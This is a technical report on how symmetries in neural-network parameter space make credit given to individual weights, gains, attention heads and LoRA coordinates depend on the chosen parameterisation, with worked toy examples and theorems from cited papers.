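# How the credit given to a trained model's individual parameters depends on its parameterisation

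## Background: one function, many parameter settings

A neural network computes a function. It takes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, and returns an output that depends on many stored numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs are good enough. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one internal signal feeds into another. A smaller number are gains, learned multipliers that scale a signal up or down. The normalisation layers of a language model, which bring internal signals to a standard size, usually have one gain for each dimension of the signal. Researchers often want to know which of a trained network's parameters matter. They rank weights by some score and delete the lowest-scoring ones, or they attribute a change in a model's behaviour after further training to a few weights.

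Many settings of a model's weights and gains compute exactly the same function. A score that depends on their values can therefore differ between two copies of a model that behave identically, and a statement such as "this weight caused the change in behaviour" may be true of one copy and false of the other.

### The smallest example

Take a model with one weight w, one gain g and one input x:

y = g·w·x

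The model computes 6x at (g, w) = (2, 3) and at every other pair whose product is 6, including (1, 6), (6, 1), (0.001, 6000) and (−2, −3). Someone who feeds in values of x and records y can learn only the product of g and w.

Larger networks have the same structure. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, treat a network as a map f(θ, x) from parameters θ and inputs x to outputs. Each value of θ gives a function of x, and different values can give the same function. Their simplest case is a network of two weight matrices with nothing between them, y = W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ by MW₁ and W₂ by W₂M⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the function unchanged because M⁻¹ and M cancel in the product. If the matrices are single numbers, this is the model y = g·w·x again, with w multiplied by M and g divided by it. Practical networks have nonlinear steps between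 their matrices, which rule out most choices of M but rarely all of them.

A *parameterisation* is the particular set of numbers and coordinates used to write a function down. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) defines the *orbit* of a model as the set of parameter settings that can be reached from it through a chosen family of changes that preserve the function. The orbit depends on which family is chosen. If the family consists of multiplying g by a positive number c and dividing w by it, the orbit of (2, 3) contains (1, 6), with c = ½, and (6, 1), with c = 3, but not (−2, −3), which needs a negative c.

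Settings on the same orbit always compute the same function, but some equivalent settings are on different orbits, even if every rescaling is allowed. For example, (0, 5) and (5, 0) both compute y = 0, and no rescaling turns one into the other. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) describes such cases in real networks and calls them accidental symmetries. If a ReLU unit, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative, never switches on for any input in the domain, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the function. Two identical hidden units can likewise divide their combined outgoing weights between them in any proportion.

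A *gauge* is one of the parameter settings that compute the same function, and a quantity is *gauge-dependent* if it changes with the gauge. In the small model, the ratio g/w is gauge-dependent because it is 2/3 at (2, 3) and 6 at (6, 1). An *observable* is a quantity that the model's input-output function determines, such as the product g·w or the output at x = 10.

When different parameter values produce the same distribution of data, data cannot settle some hypotheses about the parameters. *Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models* (Plummer, 2026) considers two rival hypotheses that both allow some distribution P. If a test choosing between them on data from P rejects the first with probability p, it rejects the second with probability 1 − p. Either could be true, so the test's two worst-case error rates add up to at least one, which is no better than a test that ignores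 the data could do. Plummer's example is a mixture of two bell curves, where the question is whether the curve labelled 1 has a higher mean than the curve labelled 2. Swapping the labels changes nothing in the data, and in the simulations the summed error stayed close to one however many samples the test received. "The gain is larger than the weight" is a hypothesis of this kind about y = g·w·x.

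The theorem limits only what can be learned from a model's behaviour. An engineer with access to the stored file can read off g and w. The claim that g exceeds w is therefore either true or false for that file, though it has no bearing on the function.

A *canonical form* is a rule that removes this ambiguity by picking one representative from each orbit. For the small model y = g·w·x, the rule could be "set the gain to 1", which gives (1, 6), or "make the two numbers equal", which gives about (2.45, 2.45). *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) uses a rule for whole layers, sorting the neurons in each by the size of their bias, the constant that a neuron adds to its input. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) points out that a suitable choice turns some of a model's matrices into the identity, which leaves a signal unchanged, so those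 matrices can be dropped. A canonical form gives every question about individual parameters a single answer, but that answer depends on the rule. In the small model, the first rule makes the weight larger than the gain, while the second makes them equal.

### Two senses of reparameterisation

In the literature, "reparameterisation" refers to two different operations. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) distinguish them in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* and reserve the word for what is called here a *change of coordinates*, which describes the same parameter values with different variables. In the small model, let u = log w and write y = g·eᵘ·x. The setting (g, w) = (2, 3) becomes (g, u) = (2, 1.10), which describes the same model. Weight normalisation, a common training technique, also changes coordinates. It describes a vector of weights by its length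 and direction, so (3, 4) becomes the length 5 and the direction (0.6, 0.8).

The other operation, a *function-preserving rewriting*, changes the parameter values but keeps the architecture, the meaning of each parameter, and the output for every input. Going from (2, 3) to (6, 1) is an example.

Both operations can change a score. For example, let the score be the gradient of the output y with respect to the weight w, which measures how fast y changes as w changes, and set x = 1. At (2, 3), the gradient is g = 2. After the change of coordinates, the gradient with respect to u is g·w = 6. After the rewriting to (6, 1), the gradient with respect to w is also 6. Someone who saw only the score go from 2 to 6 could not tell which operation had occurred, or whether the function had changed as well. Both operations can also change measures of flatness, which describe how sharply a model's error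 rises around a trained setting.

Physicists and mathematicians draw a similar contrast between passive and active transformations. In *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023) call a transformation passive, or *alias*, when it changes the coordinate system and leaves the objects alone, and active, or *alibi*, when it moves the objects. In parameter space, a change of coordinates is passive and a rewriting is active. But both only redescribe the function, so Villar and colleagues list coordinate freedom and gauge freedom together as passive symmetries, which hold by definition and need no experimental confirmation.

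Other work uses terms more loosely. Kim, for example, uses "parameter coordinates" for what this report calls a rewriting. Some rewritings also change the architecture. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) rescales the successive blocks of a network by factors that vary with depth, which requires adding a multiplier to the path that carries signals around each block. The new network computes the same function, but the original architecture has no place to store the extra multipliers. Such an argument can show that the function does not determine a quantity, but not that training might have produced the alternative version.

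### Where the terms come from

O'Raifeartaigh and Straumann, in *Early History of Gauge Theories and Kaluza-Klein Theories*, trace the word "gauge" to the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who tried in 1918 to unify gravitation and electromagnetism by letting the unit of length vary from point to point. He named the change of unit with the German *Eich-*, which refers to calibrating a measuring instrument. (*Einstein's impact on the physics of the twentieth century* dates the first use to Weyl's follow-up paper of 1919.) Einstein objected that the rate of a clock would then depend on where it had been, but atoms have stable spectra, which contradicts this. The theory failed, but after quantum mechanics was developed, Fritz London and then Weyl kept its mathematics and replaced the change of length with a change in the phase of a wave, and the name remained in use. In physics today, a gauge is a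 free choice in the description that no measurement detects, such as which point in a circuit counts as zero volts.

Research on the equivalent weight settings of neural networks goes back to Robert Hecht-Nielsen (1990). Zhao and colleagues credit him with the observation that reordering a layer's hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't affect the output. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) added sign flips. If the activation function is tanh, reversing the sign of all the weights into and out of a unit also leaves the output unchanged. For a single layer of ten distinct tanh units, these two operations alone give 10! × 2¹⁰ settings, about 3.7 billion, for one function. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), an online research notebook, discusses what continuous symmetries would imply for interpretation. If one can rotate a network's hidden units into one another,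 then a network with a unit that seems to represent a particular face has equivalents in which no single unit does, and the face unit is an accident of where the optimiser started. Such rotation is possible in purely linear layers, but a nonlinear function applied to each unit separately generally prevents it.

### What a parameter-level decomposition claims

A *parameter-level decomposition* divides a model's behaviour, or a change in its behaviour, into shares and assigns them to individual parameters or groups of parameters. The share that a parameter receives is its *credit*. Some decompositions are strict, with shares that add up to the whole. Many are only rankings that people treat as if they were shares. Five kinds are common:

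- Weight size takes the magnitude of a parameter as its importance, on the reasoning that a number near zero does little.
- Gradient size measures how fast the output or the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) changes as one nudges the parameter; Kim lists its use for choosing which attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words, to remove.
- Gradient times weight multiplies the gradient by the parameter's value, which gives a first estimate of how much the loss would change if one set the parameter to zero.
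- Credit for a change compares two checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different moments of training, and divides the difference in behaviour among the parameters that moved.
- Ablation removes or zeroes a component and measures how the output changes. A milder version in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) replaces a component's activity by its average over reference prompts and records how far the score of the correct answer falls relative to the alternative.

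The small model shows why these measures need separate treatment. By weight size, w gets more credit at (2, 3) and g gets more at (6, 1). Gradient size reverses the order at both settings, because the gradient for each number is the other number times x. But replacing either number with zero makes the output zero at every setting on the orbit.

We therefore have to sort claims about individual parameters by whether they concern the function the model computes, the parameter setting used to express that function, or the training history. Suppose a training run starts with (gain, weight) at (2, 3) and ends at (4, 3). The slope of the function has doubled from 6 to 12, which is a fact about the function that anyone can check from inputs and outputs. In the final model the gain is larger than the weight, but this is a fact about the parameter setting, since (2, 6) computes the same 12x and reverses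 the order. That the optimiser changed the gain and left the weight alone is a fact about the training history. A log of the run could confirm it, but the initial and final functions could not, because a run from (2, 3) to (2, 6) would have started and ended with the same functions.

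## Mathematical evidence: why credit for a change depends on the parameterisation

### Two checkpoints of the small model

Suppose a model computes y = g·w·x, where g is the gain, and a training run saves two checkpoints. With x = 1, checkpoint A has (g, w) = (1, 2) and outputs 2, while checkpoint B has (g, w) = (2, 3) and outputs 6. Both parameters rose by 1 and the output rose by 4. How much of that 4 should be credited to the gain?

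If we move the parameters one at a time, the credit each gets depends on the order. If the gain moves first, it takes the output from 2 to 4, the weight then takes it from 4 to 6, and each gets 2. If the weight moves first, it takes the output only from 2 to 3, and the gain gets the remaining 3. The usual solution is to average over the orders, which credits the gain with 2.5 and the weight with 1.5. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as the contribution a player makes on arrival, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. Moving the gain alone adds 2 and moving the weight alone adds 1, but moving both adds 4. The Shapley value splits the extra unit, which appears only when both move, equally between them.

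Now leave A as it is and rewrite B. The settings (1, 6), (3, 2) and (6, 1) all compute 6x, just as (2, 3) does, so every row of this table describes the same change of function, from 2x to 6x:

| B written as | Output with B's gain and A's weight | Output with A's gain and B's weight | Credit to g | Credit to w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 6) | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| (3, 2) | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
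| (6, 1) | 12 | 1 | 7.5 | −3.5 |

The gain's share of the same improvement ranges from zero to nearly twice the total. It varies because the rule uses the outputs of hybrid models (the two middle columns), which combine one checkpoint's gain with the other's weight. The checkpoints' own functions do not determine these outputs. For example, writing B as (6, 1) leaves B's own output at 6 but raises the output of the hybrid with B's gain from 4 to 12.

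The four rows are not special. For any positive c, one can write B as (2c, 3/c), and the credit to the gain is then

2 + 2c − 3/(2c)

This expression rises steadily with c, from minus infinity to plus infinity, so a suitable rewriting can give the gain any amount of credit, and the weight gets 4 minus that amount.

Rescaling both checkpoints by the same factor does not change the credit. For example, multiplying both gains by 10 and dividing both weights by 10 makes A (10, 0.2) and B (20, 0.3). The gain rises by 10 and the average weight is 0.25, so the gain still gets 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. The weight still gets 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. If the factor is a at checkpoint A and b at checkpoint B, the formula above holds with c = b/a, so credit for a change depends on the two gauges only through the ratio of their factors.

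Parameters can receive credit even when the function has not changed. Changing the gain and weight from (2, 3) to (6, 1) leaves the output at 6, but the Shapley rule credits the gain with 8 and the weight with −8.

### Would a better sharing rule help?

For a model like this one, there is little room to choose a rule other than the Shapley rule. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) studies how to divide a change in a function's value among its variables. Its running example is a firm that buys a good abroad and spends e = a·p·c, where a is the amount bought, p the price in foreign currency and c the exchange rate. Between two quarters, a goes from 4 to 5, p from 1 to 12 and c from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each variable's change by the slope at the final values gives credits of 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5.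 The Shapley rule averages each variable's contribution over the six orders in which the three variables can change. It gives credits of about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

Sun and Sundararajan then proved a uniqueness theorem for multilinear functions, in which no term contains a variable to a higher power than the first. (The theorem also allows added terms that each depend on one variable.) Exactly one rule satisfies five conditions:

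- A variable that never affects the result gets no credit.
- The credits for a sum of two functions are the sums of the credits for each.
- The names of the variables make no difference.
- A variable that rises gets no negative credit if the function never falls as it rises, and likewise in reverse.
- The units and zero point of any single variable make no difference.

That rule is the average over orders. Since g·w·x is multilinear, anyone who accepts the conditions must credit g with 2.5 and w with 1.5 for the checkpoints as first written, and with 7.5 and −3.5 once B becomes (6, 1). The last credit is negative because w fell from 2 to 1, so it isn't a defect of the rule. Sun and Sundararajan point out that a negative share makes no sense when partners split a cost, but can make sense when a variable moves in the wrong direction.

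The condition on units protects against rescaling only when the same conversion applies to both the starting and final values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) justifies the condition on the grounds that credits should be the same whether temperatures are recorded in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Suppose, however, that the firm's supplier is in a country that removes two zeros from its currency between the quarters. The firm buys one unit each quarter. The price falls from 100 to 1, the exchange rate rises from 0.01 to 1, and the firm spends 1 in both quarters. The rule credits the price with about −50 and the exchange rate with about +50. An accountant would convert the old prices into the new currency before comparing them. Two checkpoints have no official conversion rate between their parameters, and one cannot be derived from the functions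 they compute.

Dropping some of the five conditions does not solve the problem either. Suppose we require only that the credits add up to the total change, that a parameter that did not move gets none, and that the credits stay the same when B is rewritten. If B is written as (1, 6), the gain has not moved, so it gets 0 and the weight gets 4. If B is written as (3, 2), the weight has not moved, so it gets 0 and the gain gets 4. No rule can therefore meet all three requirements. Splitting every change equally would meet the first and third, but it would give half the credit to a weight that did not move.

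Comparing ratios does not remove the dependence on parameterisation either. From A to B, the output tripled, the gain doubled, and the weight grew by a factor of 1.5. Since 2 × 1.5 = 3, these factors account for the whole change, regardless of the order in which the parameters change. But if B is written as (6, 1), the gain grew sixfold and the weight halved, and these factors also account for the whole change, since 6 × ½ = 3.

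A better reply is that the run ended at (2, 3), not (6, 1). The credits of 2.5 and 1.5 then describe the training history, provided that nobody rewrote the model between the two checkpoints, but they do not describe how the function 2x differs from 6x.

### The chain rule for small changes

For small changes, one can derive exactly which reparameterisations preserve credit. Let the output y depend on parameters θ₁, …, θₙ, and change each by a small amount dθᵢ. To first order, the output changes by

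dy = Σᵢ (∂y/∂θᵢ) dθᵢ

and the i-th term is the natural candidate for the credit of parameter i. Now describe the same parameters by new coordinates φ₁, …, φₙ. The chain rule converts the slopes and the changes:

∂y/∂φⱼ = Σᵢ (∂y/∂θᵢ)(∂θᵢ/∂φⱼ)

dφⱼ = Σₖ (∂φⱼ/∂θₖ) dθₖ

Multiplying the two and adding over all j gives dy again, because the conversion factors form inverse matrices and cancel. The total first-order change is therefore the same in every coordinate system.

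A separate term has no such guarantee. Written out in the old coordinates, the term for φⱼ is

(∂y/∂φⱼ) dφⱼ = Σᵢ Σₖ (∂y/∂θᵢ)(∂θᵢ/∂φⱼ)(∂φⱼ/∂θₖ) dθₖ

If each new coordinate depends only on the corresponding old one, all the products vanish except the one with i = k = j. Its two conversion factors multiply to one, so the credit is unchanged. Replacing w with u = log w is an example. At (2, 3), this triples the slope, but raising w by 0.03 raises u by only about 0.01, so the credit is 0.06 in both parameterisations. If a new coordinate mixes several old ones, other products are nonzero and the credit changes.

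The algebra is the same for a function-preserving rewriting, because the rewritten model has the same output. Kim states that the gradient at the new parameter setting is the old gradient times the transposed inverse of the matrix that maps small changes in the old parameters to changes in the new ones. This inverse cancels the matrix when one multiplies the gradient by the parameter change, as long as both checkpoints undergo the same rewriting.

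When the rescaling itself drifts from one checkpoint to the next, an extra piece appears. Let g′ = c·g and w′ = w/c, and let c change by dc along with the parameters. The two terms become

w′ dg′ = w dg + y·dc/c

g′ dw′ = g dw − y·dc/c

The sum of the credits is unchanged, but y·dc/c has moved from the weight's credit to the gain's. If both parameters rise by 0.01 from A, where the output is 2, the credits are 0.02 for the gain and 0.01 for the weight. If c also drifts from 1 to 1.01, the credits become about 0.04 and −0.01, so a one per cent rescaling that changes no output reverses the sign of the weight's credit.

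A large change from A to B is the sum of small changes along a path between them. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) gives the relevant theorem for a method that assigns credit to a network's inputs. Along any smooth path, the credits add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends, but the individual credits depend on the path. The proof also covers networks with ReLU units, which have kinks, if the path does not run along a kink. The paper's example is the function x₁·x₂ on a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The credit of x₁ is the area under the path and the credit of x₂ is the area above it, and the two areas together fill a square of area 1.

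The gain and the weight can be plotted in the same way, with g on the horizontal axis and w on the vertical axis. The gain's credit is the area under the path from (1, 2) to (2, 3). This area is between 2 and 3 if neither parameter ever falls along the path, and it is 2.5 for the straight line, which agrees with the Shapley rule. The choice among such paths can therefore change the gain's credit by at most 1, whereas rewriting B moves the end of the path and can change the credit without limit. The path that training followed is one candidate, and a later section discusses it.

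Sun and Sundararajan proved that the straight-line rule and the average over orders agree only for the class of functions in their uniqueness theorem. Replacing w with u = log w turns the model into g·eᵘ, which is outside that class. The average over orders still credits the gain with 2.5, because it uses only the outputs of the two checkpoints and the two hybrids. A line that is straight in (g, u) is curved in (g, w), so the straight-line rule credits the gain with about 2.47. The difference is small here, but it shows that reparameterising a single coordinate is harmless for every rule only when changes are small or the conversion is linear.

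### What a partial derivative holds fixed

Mixed coordinates are a bigger problem for assigning credit because a partial derivative measures how y responds to one variable while the others stay fixed, so its value depends on what the others are.

The derivative of a quantity with respect to one variable depends on which other variables are held fixed. Suppose y = a + b. If b is fixed, y rises by one unit for each unit of a, so the derivative is 1. The same situation can be described by a and the sum s = a + b. If s is fixed, b must fall by as much as a rises, so y does not change and the derivative is 0. If we instead use a and the difference d = b − a, then y = 2a + d, and the derivative with d fixed is 2. The variable a has the same value in all three descriptions. But if a and b both rise by 1, y rises by 2, and the credit given to a is 1, 0 or 2 depending on the description.

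If the small model's coordinates are the gain g and the product p = g·w, its output is p. The derivative of the output with respect to g at fixed p is then 0, because changing g at fixed p moves along the orbit, where the output does not change. The gain therefore gets no credit, although the change of coordinates leaves the model itself unaltered.

Muriithi, Thapar and Berndt (2026) met the same difficulty in *Parameter-Level Attribution of Symmetry in Trained Networks Though Parameter-Wise Functional Sensitivity* when they tried to find which parameters of a trained network would have to move for its learned function to rotate. Many combinations of parameter changes can have the same effect, so they pick the smallest, but which one is smallest depends on the gauge. In the small model, when the output is raised slightly with the least possible dg² + dw², the gain supplies 9/13 (69 per cent)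 of the increase at (2, 3) and 1/37 (3 per cent) at (6, 1).

Muriithi and colleagues therefore weigh each parameter's change by its effect on the output before they look for the smallest combination. Rescalings of this kind then don't affect the result. They also note that the choice of scaling only ever affected how the function's overall change was divided among the parameters, not the overall change itself. In the small model, the corrected method gives the gain and the weight half the credit each at every setting on the orbit, so the answer is stable but no longer distinguishes between them.

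The same effect occurs in gradient descent, where the gauge influences the change itself as well as the credit for it. If training pushes the output up with a step size of 0.01, one step from (2, 3) raises it from 6 to about 6.13, mostly through the gain. One step from (6, 1) raises it to about 6.37, almost entirely through the weight. Kim proves the general version for two matrices that a model uses only through their product. Rescaling them against each other can make the effect of one gradient step on the product arbitrarily large, unless both first-order contributions to that effect are zero. Two models that compute the same function in different gauges can therefore compute different functions after a single training step, even with the same data and settings.

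### Any ranking by gradient size

Many scores use the gradient alone, without multiplying it by a change in the parameter, which would cancel the effect of a rescaling. Kim shows how wrong such scores can be.

His theorem concerns a model with at least two components, each containing a pair of weight matrices A and B that one can rescale against each other. An attention head is the standard example. It has a query matrix and a key matrix, and it uses their *paired product*, the product of two matrices that enter the function only together, to decide how much each word draws on each of the others. Doubling one matrix and halving the other changes nothing in the output. The score S of a component is the joint size of its two gradients:

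S² = a + b

where a is the squared norm of the loss gradient for A (the sum of its squared entries) and b is the same for B. Dividing A by c and multiplying B by c makes the gradient for A larger by c and the gradient for B smaller by c. The score on the rest of the orbit is therefore

S² = a·c² + b/c²

By the theorem, choosing a suitable scale c for each component can put the components in any strict order by S without changing the function. The lowest-ranked component can therefore become the highest-ranked, and any set of k components can become the top k or the bottom k.

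The proof depends only on the shape of this curve. The first term grows without limit as c grows, and the second does as c shrinks towards zero. S² has a minimum of 2√(ab), where the two terms are equal, and since the curve is continuous, S² takes every value from this minimum upwards. We can therefore set a different target for each component, in the desired order and all above the largest of the components' minima, and solve for the scale that brings each component to its target. Each scale comes from a quadratic equation in c², and Kim writes out the solution.

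Rescaling can reverse the order of two heads' scores without changing which words either head attends to. For example, a head with a = b = 1 has a squared score of 2, and a head with a = b = 4 has a squared score of 8. Rescaling the first head with c = 3 raises its squared score to 9 + 1/9, or about 9.1, which is above the second head's. Smaller gaps can be reversed with smaller scales. Raising a head's score S by a tenth takes a scale of about 1.4 if the head is at its minimum, but only about 1.1 if it is far from its minimum.

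The conditions on the theorem tell us where it applies:

- Each component must have its own scale. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head, so they have to share a scale as well. The theorem then permits any ranking of the groups, but not of the heads within a group.
- Neither gradient may be zero. The case that matters is a component where both are zero, because its score is then zero at every scale and nothing can lift it off the bottom.
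- The rescaling must leave the loss unchanged as well as the function. A loss that includes a penalty on the size of the weights fails this test, because the penalty differs between settings that compute the same function.

The theorem proves that a model's function does not determine the ranking of its parameters. It shows only that misleading gauges exist, though, and in practice nobody is choosing scales to reverse the ranking. How much rankings change under mild rescalings is an empirical question, which Kim's experiments address in a later section.

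### Deleting one coordinate of a low-rank product

Rescaling the parameters does not change the credit that ablation assigns to them. In the small model, for example, zeroing either parameter gave an output of zero at every setting on the orbit. Rewritings that mix coordinates can change this credit, and a common method of fine-tuning allows such rewritings.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps a large weight matrix fixed and trains a correction M = BA, where B has only r columns and A has only r rows. The correction is a sum of r pieces, one for each coordinate, and each piece is a column of B times the matching row of A. To make the adapter smaller, practitioners rank the coordinates and delete those that seem to matter least. But for any invertible r × r matrix G, replacing B by BG and A by G⁻¹A gives the same M. Kim proves that this replacement changes the set of pieces unless G only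 rescales and reorders the coordinates.

For example, when r = 2, the matrix M with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) can be factorised as BA, where B is the identity matrix and A is M. The first piece then has rows (3, 0) and (0, 0), and the second has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Deleting the first coordinate leaves only the second piece. The product is also M if B has rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) and A has rows (3, −4) and (0, 1). But the first piece now has rows (3, −4) and (0, 0), and the second has rows (0, 4) and (0, 1), so deleting the first coordinate leaves a matrix containing a 4 that is not in M. The size of the first piece, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, has risen from 3 to 5. If 100 and −100 replace 4 and −4, both pieces have a size of about 100 and almost cancel when added.

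Kim gives the exact range for the size of the piece removed by deleting a given coordinate. If r is at least 2 and neither factor has redundant coordinates, so that M has rank r, this size can take every value from σᵣ(M) upwards and no other. Here σᵣ(M) is the smallest nonzero singular value of M, which is 1 in the example. The size can't be smaller because deleting a coordinate leaves a matrix of rank at most r − 1, and no such matrix is closer to M than σᵣ(M).

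There is no upper limit because, after a change of basis, the piece has the form B·u·vᵀ·A, where the vectors u and v need only satisfy vᵀu = 1. We can add any multiple of a vector perpendicular to u to v without breaking this constraint, and the piece grows as the multiple does. When r = 1, no nonzero vector is perpendicular to u, and the single piece is M itself.

Deleting coordinate 3 can therefore do a lot of damage to one adapter but not to another that computes the same function. The theorem measures damage as distance between matrices, and a large change in M may matter less to the loss if the data rarely activate the affected directions. Even so, the effect of the deletion depends on the parameterisation, because a rewriting that mixes coordinates makes "coordinate 3" refer to a different part of M.

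### Scores that escape

The any-ranking theorem does not apply to several scores because the scale cancels inside them. The simplest is gradient times weight. If a rescaling multiplies a weight by c, it divides the gradient by c, so the product stays the same. Kim also multiplies the norm of a whole block of weights by the norm of its gradient, and the scale cancels in the same way. In the small model, gradient times weight gives 6 for the gain and 6 for the weight at every setting that computes 6x. These scores can therefore be used to compare one head with another, but not to distinguish the two halves of a pair.

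A second option is to divide each squared gradient by its average over many examples, called the diagonal empirical Fisher. The scale factors then cancel exactly only without damping, the small constant that programmers add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. One can also rescale each pair of matrices to have equal norms before taking gradients. This canonical form makes the raw gradient norm the same whichever rescaled version of the model one starts from. Finally, one can remove a head's entire output and measure how much the model's output changes, which is unaffected by any rescaling inside the head.

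Most of these defences fail when G mixes coordinates, because gradient times weight, the block norms and the diagonal Fisher then depend on the basis. Removing the output of a whole head still works, because the intervention depends on the product and not on any coordinate within it.

A more general remedy is to correct how length is measured in parameter space. Kristiadi and colleagues do this for flatness by combining the matrix of second derivatives with a metric, the rule that assigns lengths to parameter changes, and converting the metric along with everything else when the coordinates change. Applying the same idea to the gradient, with a metric that measures how far the model itself moves, gives the natural gradient. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) qualifies this for models with more parameters than they need. Different parameter changes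 can then produce the same change in the model, so the changes that the natural gradient assigns to individual parameters still depend on the parameterisation, although their overall effect on the model does not.

Kim reaches a similar conclusion for low-rank products. He constructs a score from the gradients of B and A that equals the size of the loss gradient along the surface of all matrices of rank r. The score is the same for every invertible G, and it is zero only when both factor gradients are zero. It scores M as a whole and does not score the r coordinates separately.

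## Which weights and gains can be rewritten in standard architectures

The any-ranking theorem needs a separate free scale for every component. Whether a model has one depends on the operation between neighbouring matrices. Take a layer

y = W₂σ(W₁x + b)

where σ has no parameters of its own, and replace W₁ by MW₁ and b by Mb. The signal z that enters σ becomes Mz. We can undo the change in W₂ if some invertible matrix M′ satisfies

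σ(Mz) = M′σ(z) for every z

because replacing W₂ by W₂M′⁻¹ then restores the old output. Zhao and colleagues derive rewritings for several kinds of layer from this condition. When σ does nothing, every invertible M meets it. A nonlinear σ leaves fewer choices.

### Hidden units

Feed-forward layers usually apply the same scalar function to every hidden unit, so M can be any matrix P that reorders the units:

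W₁ → PW₁, b → Pb, W₂ → W₂P⁻¹

When units are reordered, each unit keeps its credit. The reordering matters when comparing two separately trained models, because unit 17 in one has no special relation to unit 17 in the other.

Reordering a set of coordinates requires the same reordering in every array that uses them. In a transformer, each attention layer and each feed-forward layer adds its output to a running signal called the residual stream. Reordering the stream's coordinates therefore requires reordering the matching rows or columns of every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, along with every gain vector. *Interfaces and Modules* describes a compiler that determines from a model's code which arrays must be reordered together. For GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, the compiler finds 301 sets of coordinates that can be reordered independently: the residual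 stream, two sets in each of the 144 attention heads, and one in each of the 12 feed-forward layers. If a model adds a fixed positional encoding to the stream, the stream's coordinates can no longer be reordered freely.

ReLU also allows rescaling, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. With C a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, the rewriting is

W₁ → CW₁, b → Cb, W₂ → W₂C⁻¹

This gives one free number per hidden unit, so a layer with 3,072 hidden units has 3,072 of them. If the layer squares the output of the ReLU, the result scales by c², and W₂ needs C⁻² instead. With tanh, only the sign flip c = −1 works. The smooth functions GELU and SiLU, which many language models use in place of ReLU, allow no rescaling. For example, doubling the input of SiLU from 1 to 2 multiplies its output by 2.41 rather than 2.

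Many recent language models use a gated layer called SwiGLU, which multiplies two signals channel by channel:

y = W_d[SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x)]

The output of the "up" matrix W_u reaches the "down" matrix W_d only through a multiplication. As Kim notes, one can therefore multiply row j of W_u by c and divide column j of W_d by c without changing the layer's output, as long as the gate matrix W_g stays fixed. The factor c may be negative. The rows of W_g can't be rescaled this way because SiLU acts on their outputs. Ranking a layer's channels by the size of their up rows is therefore arbitrary in a way that ranking them by their gate rows is not, although the gain in front of the layer, discussed below, affects both.

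### Attention heads

An attention head of width d turns each token x (a word or part of a word) into a query W_Qx and a key W_Kx. The dot product of one token's query and another's key is the attention score for that pair. Multiplying all queries by an invertible d × d matrix M and all keys by the transposed inverse leaves every dot product unchanged:

W_Q → MW_Q, W_K → (M⁻¹)ᵀW_K

Suppose a head of width 2 has the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1). The score is 3 + 2 = 5. Let M add the second query coordinate to the first. To keep the score the same, we must subtract the first key coordinate from the second. The query becomes (3, 2), the key becomes (3, −2), and the score is 9 − 4 = 5. The first coordinate's contribution has changed from 3 to 9, and the second coordinate's from 2 to −4.

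The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head uses them to average the value vectors W_Vx. An output matrix W_O then writes the average to the residual stream. Nothing nonlinear acts between W_V and W_O, so a second matrix N is free:

W_V → NW_V, W_O → W_ON⁻¹

We can also reorder whole heads. Query, key and value biases transform with their matrices, but some biases can also change while the matrices stay fixed. Adding a constant vector to every key shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged, so in plain attention the key bias can take any value. Adding a vector v to the value bias shifts the head's output by W_Ov, which the layer's output bias can cancel. The model's final softmax allows a similar change. If we add the same vector to every row of the matrix that scores the vocabulary, all the raw scores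 (logits) shift by the same amount and the probabilities stay the same. This changes credit computed from one logit but not credit computed from the difference between two logits.

Position matters too. The sinusoidal encoding of the original transformer adds a fixed vector to each input before attention begins, so it leaves the freedom inside the heads alone. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) works inside the dot product. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. The score between positions m and n becomes

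qᵀR(m − n)k

where R is the matrix of rotations. M and its inverse now cancel only if Mᵀ commutes with R at every distance. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, describe the matrices that do. They cannot mix pairs, because the pairs rotate at different speeds, and within a pair they can only rotate and stretch both coordinates equally. That leaves two free numbers per pair, or 64 for a head of width 64, where plain attention has 64² = 4,096. Wang and Wang, in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, give the same reduction, from d² to d.

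The earlier query (1, 2) and key (3, 1) show why unequal stretching fails. Their score is 5 when the tokens are at the same position, and it happens to be 5 again after a quarter turn, which changes the key to (−1, 3). If we double the first query coordinate and halve the first key coordinate, the score at the same position is still 5, but after the quarter turn it is 1. Rotary encoding therefore makes some finer claims about a head meaningful. No permitted M changes how much a given pair of coordinates contributes to the score, so if "the slowest-rotating pair supplies most of this score" is true in one version of the head, it is true in all of them. The same claim about a single coordinate can change from true to false between versions.

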